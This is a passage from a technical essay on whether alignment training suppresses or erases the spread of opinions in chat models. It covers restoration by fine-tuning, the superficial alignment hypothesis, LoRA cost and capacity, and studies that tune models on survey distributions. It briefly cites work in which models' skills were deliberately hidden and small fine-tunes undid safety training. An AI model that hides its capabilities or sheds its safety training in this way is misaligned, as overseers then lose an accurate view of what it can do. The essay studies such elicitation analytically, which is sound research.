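Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because a chat model could have kept the parts of an ability but lost the means of combining them. For example, it might retain information about what Democrats and Republicans think about school budgets and how many there are of each, and need only to relearn how to combine the two. Relearning would be quick even though the ability itself had been lost. Greenblatt and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether small fine-tunes that undo safety training elicit a hidden capability or reintroduce it. Telling these apart requires a control that measures how fast a comparable model learns the ability if it never had it.

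### Restoration as evidence

The argument works better as a matter of degree than as a proof. Cheap restoration favors suppression to the extent that it is more likely under suppression than under erasure:

likelihood ratio = P(cheap | suppressed) / P(cheap | erased)

Multiplying the prior odds of suppression by this ratio gives the odds after the experiment. Suppose a small fine-tune would succeed 95 percent of the time if the variety were suppressed. The ratio then depends on how often the fine-tune would succeed if the variety were erased.

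| Chance of cheap success if suppressed | Chance if erased | Likelihood ratio | Belief in suppression, from 50% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 95% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 61% | 28% |

The same successful experiment is strong evidence in the top row and very weak evidence in the bottom row. Making the fine-tune more reliable would hardly help, because even if it always worked when the ability was only suppressed, the ratio in the bottom row would rise only to 1.7. Researchers have to find out how often the fine-tune would work on a model without the ability.

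That chance depends on what counts as success. If success means higher entropy or percentages that roughly resemble a survey's, the chance may be higher than 0.60, which would weaken the argument, because almost any model can learn to spread its answers. The chance should be far lower if success means predicting the order of the minority views on unseen questions, which is much harder without prior knowledge. Success by this second measure can therefore be much stronger evidence that the views were suppressed rather than erased.

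Failure is harder to interpret. With the figures in the top row, a failed fine-tune would cut belief in suppression from 50 percent to 5 percent. But those figures apply only if fine-tuning nearly always succeeds when the ability is there, and fine-tunes fail for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid models' skills and found that training on demonstrations that were often wrong left part of the skill hidden, however many demonstrations they used. Reinforcement learning can also fail if the model never produces a good answer to reward.

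Fine-tuning may fail to restore varied opinions because of faults in the data or settings, even if the model still has them. A dataset that gives only the majority answer to each question would train the model to stay narrow, and a very low learning rate might barely change it. If such faults reduced the chance of success under suppression to 0.50, with 0.05 under erasure, a failure would lower belief in suppression only from 50 to 34 percent. A researcher who wants to argue for erasure should first show that the same data and settings restore variety in a model known to have retained it.

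### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The prior odds matter too, and the best-known reason to favor suppression from the start is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Lake and colleagues took their results to support. Zhou, Liu and colleagues first proposed it in *LIMA* (2023), where they described alignment as selecting a "subdistribution of formats" for interacting with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons, and as good as or better than those of OpenAI's feedback-tuned DaVinci003 in 65 percent. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, yet the model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts.

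If alignment only selects a format, the formats it doesn't select should remain in the model. LIMA shows that light training on 1,000 examples is enough to make an assistant, but developers of chat models often train far more heavily, with millions of examples and reinforcement learning. This heavier training may do damage that 1,000 examples would not. The number of opinions a model expresses may also depend on more than format.

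Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found limits to the claim. When they fine-tuned base models, accuracy rose as a power law in the number of examples across mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In the mathematics and multi-step tasks, style and format stopped improving much after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving. Llama-3 8B scored 46.5 percent on a school mathematics test after training on 1,000 mathematics problems, and 14.7 percent after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the LIMA-trained model's replies on that test in 84.4 percent of comparisons. Scoring a restored model by how convincing its answers look could be just as misleading.

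They also built a set of 100 news events from after the model's training cutoff and concluded that models can learn and use new knowledge after pretraining. This counts against the fourth premise, since a set of survey results is also a list of facts.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend a more precise version of the hypothesis. They define a task's complexity at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The hypothesis is then that many tasks with high complexity have low complexity once the program can use a pretrained model. The program may contain compressed training examples, a small set of added weights or a prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent on school mathematics. No unadapted model in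 the study had reached 30 percent.

Because the score is part of the definition, continued improvement with more data no longer contradicts the hypothesis. A little information may be enough for a good score, while a much better score may require far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also respond to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counts as superficial only what a change to the model's output layer can achieve. By that standard, superficial knowledge was enough for safety and for removing toxic language but fell short on mathematics and truthfulness. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what can be read out so simply.

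Their definition has the same structure as the likelihood ratio. A short program is evidence of what the model holds only if the task would need a long one without the model. Spreading answers evenly over four options takes a very short program even without a model, so doing it with a short program is no evidence of what the model holds. Matching the public on hundreds of unseen questions would be much better evidence. The measurements also give only upper limits on program length, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. This is another reason a failed attempt at restoration can't establish erasure. The experiments mainly tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and none measured varied opinion.

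### Wrappers over earlier skills

The hypothesis is about where abilities come from. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) instead examines what fine-tuning does to an ability a model already has. It uses models small enough to inspect and a stricter definition of capability, under which a model has a capability if a linear readout can extract the right result from some layer, whatever the model finally outputs.

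In their main experiment, they trained a small language model to do tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs in strings from an artificial grammar. In one condition, 99.9 percent of the sampled counting tasks asked about the letter *a* and 0.1 percent about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* instead, at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could always answer correctly by counting the *a*s and adding one.

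The evidence suggests it did roughly that. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and damaged the new ability to count *b*. Linear readouts could also still recover the number of *a*s from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the added piece a *wrapper*, a small, localized change on top of a skill that still runs underneath. They found similar results in transformers whose counting program they had written directly into the weights. The higher learning rate did more harm to the old skill in some conditions, so the lower learning rate may partly explain why the wrappers were thin.

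They then reversed the process by training the models to count *a* again. When *b* had been common enough in pretraining, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 iterations. When *b* had been rare, the condition that produced the clearest wrappers, it took about 3,000. A comparison model that had first learned to count *b* needed 4,500 to learn to count *a*, and managed it only at the higher learning rate. Reviving the skill was faster than learning it for the first time in every case, but when *b* had been rare, it took only a third fewer iterations.

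A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they took a model that had never seen twists in pretraining and trained it in the same way. One of the fine-tuned models started level with the control, with twists in 12 percent of its stories:

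| Iterations of retraining | Twists removed by fine-tuning | Twists never in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Suppression would predict the early lead, but these percentages are uncertain. Nearly all the figures in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, in which case the lead at 30 iterations is nine stories to five. The loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level that the control models never reached.

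The control also shows roughly how easily a model can learn something it never had. If "cheap" meant producing twists in half the stories within 30 iterations, the fine-tuned model would pass and the control would fail. With a limit of 3,000 iterations, both would pass, so the result would not distinguish suppression from erasure.

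## The cost of a fine-tune in examples, parameters and compute

Researchers call a fine-tune cheap when it needs few iterations, few examples, few trained parameters, little computing time or little money. A run can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Which measure matters depends on the question. The amount of training data limits how much a fine-tune could have taught the model, so it is relevant to whether an ability was suppressed or erased. The price only affects who could afford the run.

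### One small run and its costs

Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model with 8 billion parameters on 300 pairs of survey questions and answers. Each pair is 200 tokens long, and training goes through the set three times, updating the model after every 10 pairs.

| Cost | How to work it out | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Distinct question-and-answer pairs | 300 |
| Trained parameters | Numbers that training may change | About 20 million, with a small LoRA |
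| Training steps | Examples × passes ÷ batch size | 90 |
| GPU time | Arithmetic operations ÷ processor speed | About 30 seconds |
| Money | GPU time × hourly price | About 2 cents |

The last two rows assume a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 200 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. Real runs cost more, because loading the model and testing it afterwards can easily take longer than half a minute of training.

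The number of examples is an incomplete measure of how much training a fine-tune involves. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) planned 1,008 fine-tunes on tasks from customers of their employer, Baseten. Every run made one pass over 5,000 examples, but the number of tokens per example differed about twentyfold between datasets. The number of steps ranged from 78 in batches of 64 to 625 in batches of 8, and smaller batches reached a lower loss on the same data.

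The amount of information in a survey dataset depends on what each example contains. If each of the 300 examples gives one person's choice among four options, the dataset holds at most 600 bits about those choices. If each gives the full percentages, at up to 17.4 bits per question, the total is up to about 5,200 bits. Written opinions of 200 tokens each would come to roughly 60,000 bits, since typical training text has a loss of about one bit per token according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. A paper could describe any of these datasets as "300 examples", although a model could learn up to a hundred times as much from the written opinions as from the single choices.

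### How a low-rank fine-tune works

A large language model contains hundreds of weight matrices. Each is a grid of numbers W that turns a list of numbers x into a new list, Wx. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. A low-rank fine-tune works differently:

1. The software freezes W.
2. It adds two thin matrices, A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The number r is the *rank*, often between 1 and 64.
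3. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model's answers don't change at first.
4. During training, the model computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, where α is a fixed scaling factor. The software adjusts only A and B to reduce the loss.
5. Afterwards, the developer can keep A and B as a separate file, called an *adapter*, or add them to the original matrix: W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

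W contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B contain 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.4 percent of W.

The product BA is nevertheless a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it can change all 16.8 million weights. But the pattern of the changes is restricted, because the matrix A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 8, and the adapter computes everything it adds to the output from those 8.

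LoRA reduces arithmetic much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters. For each token, full fine-tuning performs about three multiplications per weight: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers and one to work out how W should change. LoRA avoids only the last of these. By Thinking Machines' formula, an N by N matrix needs 3N² multiplications under full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr under LoRA. For the matrix above, that is 50.3 million compared with 33.8 million, so LoRA does 67 percent of the arithmetic while training 256 times fewer parameters.

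LoRA reduces memory use more than it reduces anything else. Full fine-tuning stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and it usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model. LoRA needs only slightly more processors than running the model.

Across nine models, O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA never beat full fine-tuning in 72 matched comparisons, but it achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3 to 13 percent as many parameters. They measured loss on customers' tasks, such as support and leasing, where the training data had deliberately consistent answers, whereas opinion data is inconsistent by nature.

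That difference may matter when labelers disagree. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) used a dataset in which 100 people labeled each item. On items where they disagreed, loss rose during LoRA training but largely did not under full fine-tuning. This is a single preprint, and the labels concern logical inference between sentences rather than opinions. Still, if a LoRA fails to restore varied opinions, researchers should try full fine-tuning before concluding that the model has lost them.

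Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, even when they score the same. A LoRA that restores a base model's answers has therefore not necessarily reversed what alignment training did to the weights.

### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter with 20 million parameters is a quarter of a percent of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much information an adapter can hold by training adapters to memorize random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it took 704 bits to specify, and pretraining could not help predict it. If a trained model could encode a sequence in fewer bits, the saving had to be memorized information.

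In tests by Tan and colleagues, adapters on a very small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. On models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the smallest adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped. At 2 bits each, the 40 million parameters of a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes, although the tests did not include models that large.

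The rank-8 adapter for the single matrix above could store about 131,000 bits, 25 times as much as the survey percentages for 300 questions require. Fewer than 3,000 trained parameters could store those percentages. The size of an ordinary LoRA therefore doesn't support the claim that the fine-tune was too small to have taught the model the spread of opinion.

An adapter can store information without building on anything the model already knew. Once training could also adjust the overall scale of the model's output scores, an adapter on a randomly initialized model stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 stored by one on a pretrained model.

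These are upper limits, and the adapters needed up to 256,000 training steps to approach them. A short fine-tune stores much less, but it can still store facts. Tan and colleagues placed secret codes among 2,000 training examples and trained on the set three times. The adapter stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared in four examples. For an eight-digit code, it stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits when the code appeared in one example and 18.9 when it appeared in four. The percentages for one survey question contain more information than the two-digit code and less than the eight-digit one, so a fine-tune that repeats each result a few times could plausibly memorize much of it.

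Adapters of equal size can differ in capacity. Adapters on a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much as those on its attention layers, which move information between tokens. Measuring how much an adapter has learned is more direct than counting its parameters. Donoway and colleagues propose dividing excess description length, the number of generalizable bits a model takes from its training data, by the number of trained parameters. According to *Bits That Count* (2026), capacity limits measured this way predict when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning.

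The number of parameters that changed is also a poor measure of how much a model learned. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on five sets of 1,920 examples, then reset 20 percent of its parameters to their values before fine-tuning. Scores on the training data rose for four of the five sets, in one case from 83.4 to 89.1 percent, so many of the changes had evidently been useless or harmful.

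### Recovery from a handful of parameters

An adapter with tens of parameters, rather than millions, can be too small to hold its training data. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025), reports experiments in training a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50 percent of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. These counts are upper limits on the minimum needed, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same results with fewer.

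A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. For illustration, a curve on a logarithmic scale that passes through 50 percent at 100 parameters and 95 percent at 10,000 has the formula

share recovered = 1 / (1 + (100/n)^0.64)

where n is the number of trained parameters. It gives 19 percent at 10 parameters, 81 percent at 1,000 and 99 percent at 100,000. On this curve, the first half of the gap takes 100 parameters and the next 45 points take a hundred times as many. A claim that recovery was cheap means little unless it says how much was recovered.

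The pattern held across several task formats, subjects and model families, but the experiments measured task performance, not the spread of opinions. They also moved pretrained models towards fully fine-tuned ones, whereas restoring variety means moving a chat model back towards its base model.

A similar experiment on opinions would be worth doing because training so few parameters puts a hard limit on how much information it can add. One hundred parameters stored as 16-bit numbers hold at most 1,600 bits, less than a third of what is needed to store the percentages for 300 questions. If the tuned model correctly predicted minority views on hundreds of unseen questions, those predictions would have to come mostly from what was in the model before the fine-tune. More evenly spread answers could come from the fine-tune alone, because a single trained parameter that scales all of the model's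 scores works like a temperature setting.

A fine-tune that trains few parameters can still involve a lot of training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model to 91 percent on a school mathematics test by training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. They used reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem and three passes, so the model wrote 90,000 solutions per run. They tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each and reported the best rate. The 21 runs produced about 1.9 million solutions in total.

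The size of the improvement is unclear. The text gives the untrained model's score as 76 percent, but the results table lists 88.2 percent for that model and 76.0 percent for a smaller one in the same family. The average over six mathematics tests is a better measure. On that average, training 196 parameters closed 87 percent of the gap to full fine-tuning.

The method may not transfer easily to opinions, because a survey question has no single correct answer to reward. Training on example answers is the more obvious choice, but the tiny adapters did worse with it. Morris and colleagues reached only 83 percent on the school test when they trained 13 parameters on written solutions. They suggest that a model learning from examples has to absorb irrelevant details as well as useful ones.

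Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers that the model already produces, so it would give better evidence of suppression if someone could make it work for opinions. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the model learned none of the planted codes through reinforcement learning, because it almost never produced them by chance and so was almost never rewarded for them.

### What a claim of cheapness should report

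Measuring the share of the gap recovered requires a control, because a fine-tune can improve a model's score without repairing anything. In *No Free Swap* (2026), researchers removed one layer from a 36-layer language model and trained a LoRA on Wikipedia text for 200 steps. The damaged model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended at about 17.6, lower than the intact model's original 23.5. But the same training took the intact model to 17.3, because both models had adapted to the style of the test text. Measured against this control, the LoRA repaired 60 percent of the damage from removing one layer, and only 48 percent from removing three. For opinions, the equivalent control is to give the base model the same fine-tune as the chat model.

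The report should also include the scale of the original alignment training, where developers have published it. For the non-reasoning Olmo 3 assistant, the supervised stage alone used about 2.2 million examples, more than 7,000 times as many as the invented run above. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, took 10,400 training steps and 5.3 million sampled answers.

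Such contrasts can exaggerate how much the original training changed the model. Thinking Machines estimate that this kind of reinforcement learning provides about one bit of information per sampled answer, or 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) has more parameters than that, and they predict that one could reproduce the result. If a small adapter could hold everything the original training added, it is less surprising that another small adapter can reverse it.

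Failed runs also use compute. Of O'Neill and colleagues' 1,008 planned runs, 38 failed to improve on the untrained model, all of them LoRA runs at the highest learning rate. Someone who repeats a successful recipe doesn't have to search for it again, so a report should list the compute for the final run and the search separately.

For the invented run, a fair statement might read as follows, with the number of trial runs, both recovery figures and the size of the original training made up for the purpose:

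- **Data:** 300 survey questions with full percentages, about 5,200 bits, in three passes
- **Training:** a rank-8 LoRA on all weight matrices, with about 20 million trained parameters and 90 steps
- **Compute:** 30 GPU-seconds and 2 cents for the final run, after 20 trial runs
- **Recovery:** 60 percent of the gap in Jensen-Shannon divergence on unseen questions, or 45 percent measured against a base model given the same fine-tune
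- **Original alignment training:** 2.2 million examples in the supervised stage, with later stages unknown

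## Experiments that fine-tune models to match human opinion distributions

The most direct way to find out whether a chat model can regain varied opinions is to train it on varied human answers and test it again. Three studies did this and also tested the matching base model, so their results show how much of the gap between the two models the training closed. All three used thousands of training examples. Two smaller studies did not test a base model, and one of them trained chat models to make random choices, such as picking a number, rather than give opinions.

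### How to train on a spread of answers

Fine-tuning a model on one answer per question trains it to settle on that answer. Researchers who want a spread of answers can instead train the model to match the percentage of people who chose each one. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that are not part of OpinionQA. For each question, they had the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Republicans, Hindus and people with incomes of $100,000 or more. This gave them about 70,000 training examples, each containing one question and the percentages of one group that chose each answer.

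The prompt names the group and asks the question. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters and the group's percentages. This divergence is the excess loss from the education example. Suh and colleagues trained only a rank-8 LoRA on two matrices in each layer. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, this is 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06 percent of the model.

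They measured the results with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the probability moved, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. For ordered options the formula is

W = Σ |F(i) − G(i)|

where F(i) and G(i) are the two distributions' total shares for option i and every option before it. On the education question, the running totals are 53.8, 87.9 and 96.1 percent for the public and 97, 98 and 99 percent for the invented chat model. The differences add up to 0.56 of a step, or 0.19 of the scale's full length. The averages in these studies appear to be fractions of the full length.

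By this measure, base Llama-2-7B was 0.173 from the groups' real answers on OpinionQA before fine-tuning. Training on the percentage of each group that chose each answer reduced the distance to 0.106. Training on only each group's most popular answer reduced it to 0.163, so most of the benefit came from including the less popular answers.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used almost the same method for countries. Each of their 6,841 training examples pairs one of 46 countries with one of 150 questions from the World Values Survey. They also trained a LoRA and tested it on new questions, new countries, and new questions paired with new countries.

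### Spectrum Tuning

Percentages are available for survey questions but not for most other kinds of variety, such as the haikus people write. Spectrum Tuning, the method of Sorensen and colleagues, therefore learns from individual outputs. Its training data covers dozens of tasks, where a task is any single source of varied outputs: one person's survey answers, a collection of poems in the same form, or random draws from a normal distribution. The procedure is as follows:

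1. The software picks a task and takes its description and a set of examples. An example is an output, together with the question it answers if there was one.
2. It puts the examples in random order and writes them one after another below the description, with a marker at the end of each output. A sequence can be up to 1,024 tokens long.
3. In a fifth of the sequences, it leaves out the description.
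4. It calculates the cross-entropy loss on the outputs only, and ignores the description and the questions. If the description is missing, it also ignores the first output, because nothing has yet indicated what the task is.
5. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and goes through the data only once.

The model has to predict the first output from the description alone. Many outputs would fit, so the loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over them in the right proportions. By the tenth answer from the same person, the earlier nine give a good idea of that person's views, so the model can do better by narrowing its predictions to match. Going through the data only once matters because repetition would reward memorizing particular answers.

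The models learn to match distributions mostly from the first output. When Sorensen and colleagues calculated the loss on the first output only, the tuned models' average divergence from human and other target distributions was 0.067, about the same as the full method's 0.069. When they used only the last output, it was 0.103.

The main run used 38,800 sequences. About 7,500 of them came from votes in online town halls and 3,000 from people's answers to OpinionQA questions. The test tasks came from other sources, including GlobalOpinionQA. However, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both contain Pew surveys, so their questions may be similar in style.

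Sorensen and colleagues list no adapter in their settings, so they probably trained all 8 to 14 billion weights of each model. Training took four large GPUs between 16 and 30 hours per model, or 64 to 120 GPU-hours, so it was not cheap. But the run updated the weights only about 19 times, because each batch held 2,048 sequences. The researchers later suspected that they had trained too little, and smaller batches of 256 sequences, which allow about 150 updates, lowered the divergence further to 0.063.

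### How close the chat models came

Sorensen and colleagues started their main run from base weights and repeated it from chat weights. Suh and colleagues trained both the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, and Cao and colleagues did the same with Llama-3-8B. The table gives the distance from the target answers before and after training, so lower figures are better. The first, fourth and fifth rows use Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the other two use Wasserstein distance.

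| Test | Chat | Base | Chat after tuning | Base after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven held-out tasks (Sorensen) | 0.228 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| OpinionQA (Suh) | 0.308 | 0.173 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| General Social Survey (Suh) | 0.383 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.121 |
| New questions (Cao) | 0.414 | 0.241 | 0.219 | 0.225 |
| Familiar questions, new countries (Cao) | 0.347 | 0.226 | 0.115 | 0.133 |

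The first row shows the 110 percent recovery calculated earlier. The same calculation gives 147 percent for OpinionQA and 133 percent for the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. For Cao and colleagues' model, it gives 113 percent on new questions. Every tuned chat model ended up closer to people's answers than its untuned base model was.

The last two columns are also close to each other, so whether a model had been through alignment training made little difference after the same fine-tune. The chat models may have kept everything they needed for the task, or thousands of examples may be enough to bring any competent model to about the same point, whatever it had kept or lost.

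The results suggest that some effect of alignment training remains after fine-tuning. On the General Social Survey, the fine-tuned chat model was still 0.027 further from people's answers than the fine-tuned base model, although the two were almost equal on OpinionQA. The fine-tuning questions all came from Pew, so the General Social Survey is the less familiar test. Performance on it may therefore depend more on what a model learned before fine-tuning and less on what it learned from fine-tuning. But the comparison involves only one pair of models.

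The other result concerns free text, where a model has to predict a written output instead of an answer letter. Sorensen and colleagues' free-text tests include opinions that people wrote, but also chatbot replies, computer-generated statements and chemistry data. The losses in the table are relative to those of the models tuned from base weights:

| Measure | Chat | Base | Tuned from chat | Tuned from base |
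|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on free text | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Loss on multiple-choice answers | 2.62 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Different valid answers in 100 draws | 20.7 | 44.2 | 45.2 | 49.2 |

The last row comes from tasks with many correct answers, where the prompt included a description and three examples. Tuning from chat weights recovered 104 percent of the gap on that measure, 108 percent on multiple-choice answers, and only about 83 percent on free text. Choosing among answer letters may be easier to repair than predicting whole written outputs. But the free-text average mixes people's writing with other material, so the shortfall may have little to do with opinions. The 19 updates may also have been too few to undo the effects of much longer training, so the remaining 17 percent isn't good evidence of erasure.

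### Why the recovery exceeds 100 percent

Recovery above 100 percent means that fine-tuning did more than undo alignment training, and the three studies give some idea of what the extra improvement was.

Much of the extra improvement in Sorensen and colleagues' results has little to do with opinions. They report figures by task for the models tuned from base weights, which reached the same average as those tuned from chat weights. Just over half of the base-tuned models' total improvement over their untuned versions came from the task about random draws from an urn, where divergence fell from 0.085 to 0.035, averaged over the three model families. The training data contained thousands of draws from artificial distributions, so the models had plenty of practice turning described proportions into probabilities.

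The improvement on the two opinion tasks was much smaller. Average divergence fell from 0.097 to 0.086 on GlobalOpinionQA, and from 0.143 to 0.141 on the opinions of UK residents. These reductions equal 108 and 101 percent of the gap between the chat and base models, so the tuned models were roughly level with the base models on opinions, as expected if fine-tuning restores the base models' range of opinions.

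Cao and colleagues' results illustrate how fine-tuning can add information to a model. Their chat model recovered 113 percent of the gap on questions absent from the training data and 192 percent on questions that training had covered for other countries. A model trained on how 46 countries answer a question can predict the 47th country's answers fairly well, even if it previously had no information about the subject.

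These percentages depend on the measure. Cao and colleagues also report a Wasserstein distance, by which the recovery on new questions was 153 percent instead of 113. Both figures support the conclusion that the fine-tune did more than restore the model, but they differ too much for the size of the excess to be very informative.

The weakness of Suh and colleagues' untuned base model also helps explain their 147 percent. It scored 0.173 on OpinionQA, barely better than the 0.178 that a model giving every option equal weight would score. It also did not respond sensibly to the group named in the prompt. Real Americans' answers differ more as the gap in their education widens, but the base model's predictions for different education levels showed no such pattern. A model can therefore return to the base model's level in this test without predicting opinions well.

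After training, the pattern appeared, even for education levels missing from the training data. The data also contained no age groups, yet for these groups the tuned model closed about 45 percent of the gap between the untuned base model's error and the smallest error that survey sampling allows, compared with 47 percent for groups in the training data. Part of this improvement would come from better predictions about Americans in general. But the tuned model's predictions also varied by age in much the way that people's answers do, although the fine-tuning data did not include how opinion varies by age. The model presumably learned this in pretraining, in which case some of the base model's excess error came from knowledge it had but did not use in its predictions.

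This supports the idea that small fine-tunes can bring out hidden knowledge. But the detailed tests by age and education used the base model, so the chat version might not pass them after tuning.

### What the models learned about countries and answer letters

A model could improve on these tests without learning which people hold which views. Cao and colleagues checked for this by replacing the country in each test prompt with another chosen at random. On new questions, the swap raised the tuned chat model's divergence only from 0.219 to 0.243, compared with 0.414 before training. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the prompt naming the right country.

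When the prompt named the wrong country, the tuned chat model's predictions were about as far from people's answers (0.243) as the untuned base model's were with the right country (0.241). The tuned model had evidently learned how people in general spread their answers, and less about particular countries. Even after training, all the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers do.

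Some of what looks like lost opinion may also be a bias toward certain answer letters. Suh and colleagues found that the untuned chat model often gave most of its probability to one letter, such as A, regardless of whose opinions it was predicting. Fine-tuning can remove this bias without changing anything we would call an opinion. The bias may help explain why the chat model's distance on OpinionQA was so large before fine-tuning.

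The order of the options still mattered after training. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options in the test questions, the tuned chat model's average divergence rose from 0.177 to 0.218. That is far below the untuned model's 0.387, but the tuned model had partly learned where answers tend to fall on the list. Surveys often put their options in a standard order, from "very" to "not at all", so a model can learn a typical distribution of answers across those positions without using the content of the question.

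### What smaller fine-tunes achieved

None of the results so far shows that a few hundred examples would be enough. Sorensen and colleagues trained on 3,900 sequences, a tenth of the full data, but only starting from base weights. The average divergence was 0.086, slightly worse than the untuned base models' 0.083. If the batches were the same size as in the main run, the weights were updated only twice. This run can't show what 3,900 sequences would do for a chat model.

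They also trained the base models on an equal amount of data from tests with right answers, such as general-knowledge quizzes, and divergence rose from 0.083 to 0.111. This supports their suggestion that extensive training on such tasks helps to narrow the range of opinions chat models express, since a small amount had a visible effect even without reinforcement learning.

Suh and colleagues trained three base models on different amounts of their data, which gives a learning curve and is more useful than a single small run. A random quarter of the data, about 17,500 examples, gave 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from the full dataset. The distance between the models' and humans' opinion distributions fell roughly in a straight line on logarithmic axes as the data grew. The researchers estimated that 25 times as much data would reduce this distance from 0.096 to 0.07 for the Mistral-7B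 base model.

Extending the same line down to 300 examples predicts a distance of about 0.16 for Mistral-7B, no better than the untuned model's 0.153. But 300 is far below the range that Suh and colleagues tested, and learning curves often change shape. A chat model also starts much further from people's answers than a base model does, and its early improvement may require little more than spreading probability more evenly across the answers. The curve gives reason to doubt that a few hundred examples can teach a base model much about particular groups, but it doesn't show how many a chat model needs to regain its variety.

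In the closest experiment on opinions, Jo fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with one billion parameters, on 70 percent of OpinionQA's 1,506 questions (about 1,054). Jo used another 15 percent to choose the best version and the last 15 percent to test it. Jo calls the model before fine-tuning the "base model", although it is a chat model, and the paper includes no test of the pretrained version. We therefore can't calculate how much of the gap between the pretrained and chat models the fine-tuning closed.

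The training target was the percentage of the public that chose each answer, as in the larger survey studies. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions. The test result is so close to the training result that memorizing the training percentages can't explain much of the improvement.

Flatter probabilities could explain a good deal of it, however. Jo also tried two methods that change only the temperature:

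| Method | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Untuned chat model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Fine-tune, on test questions | 0.13 |
| A separate temperature for each question | 0.11 |

A single temperature, chosen on the training questions, gave more than half of the fine-tune's improvement. The method in the last row shows how much flattening alone can achieve, though it is impractical because it uses the true answers to choose the temperature for each question. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options, so the fine-tune could in principle have reached 0.13 without learning anything new about which answers are more popular. Jo concludes that the fine-tune beats temperature scaling, but this is true only of the single temperature.

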